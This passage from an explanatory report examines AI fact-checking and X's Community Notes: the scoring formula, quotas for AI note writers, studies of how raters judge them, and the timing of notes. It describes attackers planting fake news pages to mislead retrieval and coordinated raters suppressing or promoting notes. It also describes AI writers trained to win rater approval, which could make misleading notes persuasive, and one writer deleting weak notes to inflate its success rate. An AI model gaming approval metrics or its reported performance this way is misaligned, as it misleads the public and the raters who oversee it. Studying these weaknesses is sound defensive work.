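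A system that declines to give a verdict too often leaves false claims uncorrected and true ones unconfirmed. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correction could plant enough conflicting material to make the system decline. As the experiments on readers showed, an inconclusive verdict can also change what people believe. The justification should therefore explain what evidence is missing and what would settle the question.

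### One vague claim and one planted page

The invented Norvale library budget shows how these safeguards work together. This time, a social media post says that "a certain northern council" quietly cut its libraries' funding by "around a third". The council's published accounts show a 12% cut. An attacker has set up a fake local newspaper website and published one article there, which says that leaked papers show a 30% cut.

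| Safeguard | Effect on the vague wording | Effect on the planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the claim | Solves the problem if the system can identify Norvale | None |
| Several queries | Help once the system has the name | Make it more likely that the system also finds the accounts |
| Curated evidence | None | Keeps the page out, but helps only if the collection includes the accounts |
| Source scoring | None | Gives the unknown website little weight |
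| Text filter | None | May remove the page if the other evidence agrees |
| Evidence on both sides | None | Puts the 12% and 30% figures next to each other |
| Adversarial training | May help if the training included similar wording | Depends on whether the training included similar false articles |
| Comparing wordings | May reveal that the verdict depends on the wording | Little, if every version retrieves the page |
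| Comparing models | Little, if all the models make the same guess | Little, if all the models retrieve the page |
| Declining to judge | Prevents a guess about which council the post means | Prevents a verdict based on the page alone |

The system has to restate the claim early, because the later safeguards can't do much until it knows which council to look up. If the post gives no other clue, the system should ask the user. Once it has the name, it benefits most from combining a search that finds the accounts with a source check that gives them more weight than the unknown website. It can then return "refuted" and explain that the cut was 12%.

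If the council hasn't published its accounts yet, the planted article may be the only detailed source. Source scoring can flag it as unreliable but can't supply the true figure, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence". A local reporter who found a real 30% cut and published it on an equally unknown website would get the same verdict until someone else confirmed the story.

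## Human raters as a check on AI-written notes

Operators can also let AI write corrections and have people decide which ones the public sees. The largest real-world test of this is Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. X displays a note under a post only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too. Unlike Grok's replies, these notes need the raters' approval before they appear.

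### Why popularity isn't enough

Raters can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the formula at the core of the system, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean is the average rating on the platform. The rater term measures how generously a person rates compared with others. The note term measures how helpful raters find a note after allowing for their generosity and viewpoints.

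X's software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings rather than asking about their politics, and it gives similar numbers to people who like the same notes. In practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The software chooses all the values together so that its predicted ratings match the actual ones as closely as possible.

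*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the two main conditions for displaying a note. The note term must be at least 0.40, and the note viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

In this invented example, 40 people rate each of two notes. The overall mean is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −0.5 while those on the right have 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
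|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 32, all "helpful" | 20, of whom 15 "helpful" |
| Right-leaning raters | 8, all "not helpful" | 20, of whom 15 "helpful" |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 80% | 75% |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note viewpoint | −1.0 | 0 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (−0.5 × −1.0) = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (0.5 × −1.0) = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches their ratings exactly. For note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0 + 0.55 + 0 = 0.75 for everyone, which is the average rating on each side. Note A has more "helpful" ratings, but the formula attributes much of its support to viewpoint, so the note fails both conditions.

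The example leaves out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works roughly as if every note started with nine ratings that add nothing to its score:

adjusted note term = note term × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

With 40 ratings, note B's adjusted term is 0.45, which is still high enough. With ten, it would be 0.29, and the note would need 24 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. The adjustment prevents a handful of friends from getting a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every other condition in this core model. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

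X combines this core model with others and with checks for coordinated rating, so the formula doesn't determine every outcome.

### How AI writers earn their place

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's operator, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). X gives these AI writers lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true.

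A new writer must first pass three automatic tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must judge at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion, and enough notes must score well. None of these tests checks whether a note is true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 had published notes for rating.

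After admission, the number of notes an AI writer can submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

If raters find 15 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and three not helpful, and the other 82 remain undecided, its hit rate is 12%, which allows up to 110 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes that received a decision, the limit falls to two a day.

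X limits submissions because AI can produce far more notes than volunteers can rate. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X displays it, and 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer.

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, therefore filters its own work heavily. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, and other models discard those that raters seem unlikely to approve. From 2 to 29 June 2026, it produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were displayed. It also deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. In that period, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

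X is also testing "collaborative notes", which begin with an AI draft that human contributors rate and help to improve. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines these notes.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

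Neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes. Purnell uses two measures. The "shown rate" is the share of all notes that X displays, and the "verdict success rate" leaves out undecided notes:

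verdict success rate = notes rated helpful / (notes rated helpful + notes rated not helpful)

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all posts: shown rate | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell, all posts: verdict success rate | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts: displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts: rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The studies seem to disagree about whether X displays human or AI notes more often, probably largely because they cover different posts. People can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that attract few raters, while AI writers write notes on posts that users have already questioned. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes did about as well as AI notes did in Purnell's whole sample.

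Li and Bakker's AI notes also tended to come later, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so the penalty for few ratings lowered the AI notes' scores more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 compared with 0.18).

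The verdict success rate probably overstates how well AI writers perform. It leaves out notes that X holds back because their support comes mostly from one side, even though one-sided support is the kind of failure the system is meant to detect. A writer that deletes weak notes before raters reject them, as the Community Writer does, can also improve its rate without writing better notes.

Both studies mainly measure approval rather than accuracy. Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes. When they criticised a note, they were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it. They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary than human notes, often because the system had tried to correct a joke or an opinion.

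### X as referee and main contributor

Within a year, AI writers were producing more than half of the displayed notes. Early in 2026, Indicator put their share at about 23% and predicted that it would reach 50% by December. But Indicator found that eight AI accounts had already written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. At the time, Indicator thought that hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts.

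In *Briefing*, an item written with Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis, DiResta (2026) reported in October that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. All six used the Community Writer. In September, they wrote more than 90% of the notes from AI writers and 55% of all displayed notes.

| Period | Writers | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | Purnell |
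| 1–21 May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | The Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of the power it had promised to its users. They found that raters approved about 9% of X's AI notes, including deleted ones, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. They think X's main advantages are access and scale, because it can use Grok and search X for free while outsiders have to pay.

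X says that people remain in charge. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer must pass the same tests, obey the same quotas and use the same public interface as any other AI writer. X has also published its code. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed daily rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

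These accounts are compatible, since writers can follow the same rules with very different resources. But X also sets the rules, chooses which posts to offer AI writers and runs the scoring system. If its model has a blind spot and no one else proposes a note, raters have nothing to approve. Grok used to look up Elon Musk's posts, which makes this a reasonable concern, although there is no evidence so far that this behavior has affected notes.

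Human writers can fill such gaps if they keep taking part. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 30% had no AI-written proposal and 42% had no human-written one. Miller and colleagues think the second figure suggests that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some may have given up writing notes. Indicator found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. But that decline began before AI writers arrived, and Purnell found no clear fall in human output during the AI writers' first seven months.

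### Coordinated raters

A group can hide a correction by lowering the note's score, without persuading anyone that the correction is false. Indicator reported that during the 2024 British election campaign, five accounts worked together to protect posts by the Conservative Party, its candidates and the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They repeatedly wrote that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. An unusually high share of notes on 84 posts lost their "helpful" status.

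Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and X didn't respond to its questions. The group sometimes made valid arguments, and it didn't always succeed. Other raters may also have contributed to the losses. The campaign predates AI writers, but AI-written notes go through the same kind of rating.

The invented note B shows why so few accounts could matter. With 24 ratings, its score is exactly 0.40, and one more "not helpful" rating would lower it to about 0.38. In Laprevotte's tests of X's existing system, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Promoting notes was much harder, with five accounts together succeeding on only 4.0% of their targets.

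Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested what would happen if such behaviour became widespread. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes from one political side, nearly all of those notes disappeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough.

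X's software ignores raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but in the simulation this filter failed once there were enough bad raters to change the outcome. The simulated raters were much simpler than real people, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Recruiting 5% of all raters would take a very large campaign, but suppressing a few chosen notes takes only a few accounts.

A group can also try to get a bad note displayed. The formula treats raters as independent judges with different viewpoints, but one group can control accounts that appear to come from opposite sides. Using X's data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. They studied only the core formula, without X's other protections. Several of them work for X, which has since added defences against this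 attack.

### AI writers that learn to please

AI writers could also weaken the human check by becoming good at winning raters' approval. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025), which Li and Bakker wrote with X staff and other researchers, proposed training AI writers on raters' feedback while leaving the final decision to people. X now does this. It trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people had found helpful, and it uses other models to predict approval when choosing posts, filtering drafts and deleting notes.

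Much of what this training rewards is good, such as clear sources and neutral language, but a model can also learn what makes a false or misleading note convincing. This resembles sycophancy, but the model adapts to a group of raters instead of one user. Raters would have trouble noticing, because they may not know the subject and rarely have time to repeat the research. Some human writers also rely on AI, and in Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok.

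Miller and colleagues cite a study from before AI began writing notes, in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. None of the evaluations described here includes an independent accuracy check of recent AI notes, which would show whether this still holds.

The quotas also discourage AI writers from covering contested subjects. A writer with a hit rate of 4% can submit only about 12 notes a day, while one with 20% can submit 500. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* follows an independent AI writer that focuses on political claims, whose developer expects it to receive a low helpfulness rating. An operator who wants a higher quota would do better to correct fake animal videos than claims about election fraud.

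### True notes that never appear

Requiring agreement between opposing sides keeps many partisan notes off X, but it can also block accurate ones. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim began with screenshots of results that the Associated Press was still updating. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none won enough agreement for X to display it.

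DiResta's AI writer has trouble finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on social media, where her system can't easily retrieve the reply. The system may have to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already published. For now, she approves each note herself before raters see it.

NewsGuard's count of false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections suggests the problem is common. According to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026), NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it examined in the weeks before the vote. The percentage implies it examined nearly 190. Musk, who owns X, had shared at least four of the false claims, and none of them had a note. He has promoted Community Notes as a way to correct anyone's posts, including his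 own.

The count doesn't show why the notes were missing. Some may never have been proposed, while others may have had too few ratings or support from only one side. More AI writing could fix only the first of these problems. Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that the scoring system also contributes. Even when every rater was honest and there was no polarisation, it failed to display 30–40% of helpful notes.

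### Notes that arrive late

X displays only about 9% of notes, according to Laprevotte, and on average they appear 26 hours after the post. By then, most people who will see the post have usually already seen it. Still, Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* quotes one of the researchers as saying that earlier notes are more likely to reduce engagement.

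AI speeds up note writing but not rating. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But Purnell found that raters took about as long to settle AI notes (a median of 6.0 hours) as human ones (6.3 hours).

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of at least five notes that X has already displayed. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. When both systems would display a note, the proposed one would have done so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Of the ratings from randomly chosen raters, 86% were "helpful" for the additional notes, compared with 91% for X's existing ones.

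The change would also reduce a single account's success rate at suppressing notes from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it would raise the success rate of five accounts at promoting them from 4.0% to 17.7%. Faster display would therefore make it easier for organised groups to get false notes in front of readers.

A proposed note can spread even if it never appears on the post. CJR reported in November 2025 that a screenshot of an incorrect proposed note had circulated even though raters never approved it.

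### Review by professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers could review AI-written notes instead of volunteers, or alongside them. Professionals are usually slower than volunteers. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterms in which the median professional fact-check appeared four days after a false story first spread. The 26-hour average for notes is measured from a particular post rather than from the start of the story, so the two delays aren't directly comparable. But professionals can publish a well-supported finding without waiting for political opponents to agree.

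Professional fact-checkers are also easier to hold accountable. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network commit to being non-partisan, disclosing their sources and methods, and correcting mistakes openly. Readers of a Community Note don't know who approved it or how carefully those people checked the evidence, although X publishes its rating data and code.

Professional fact-checking organisations have different weaknesses. A few editors make the decisions, so any bias they share can affect every verdict. The organisations may also depend on money from the platforms they check. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) warns that political pressure and Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking partnerships threaten their finances. A crowd has no single editor or funder to pressure, but outsiders can join it under false pretences. On X, the platform's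 owner also controls the rules and now supplies most of the displayed notes.

In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 29 professional fact-checkers described Community Notes and AI writers as useful additions that couldn't replace them. They have an interest in that conclusion, but their proposed division of labour makes sense. Volunteers and AI would handle simple, low-risk claims quickly, and experts would investigate complex or dangerous ones. Note writers already often cite professional fact-checks. If fact-checking organisations close, AI writers will have fewer reliable sources, and raters will have fewer ways to check what the AI has written.
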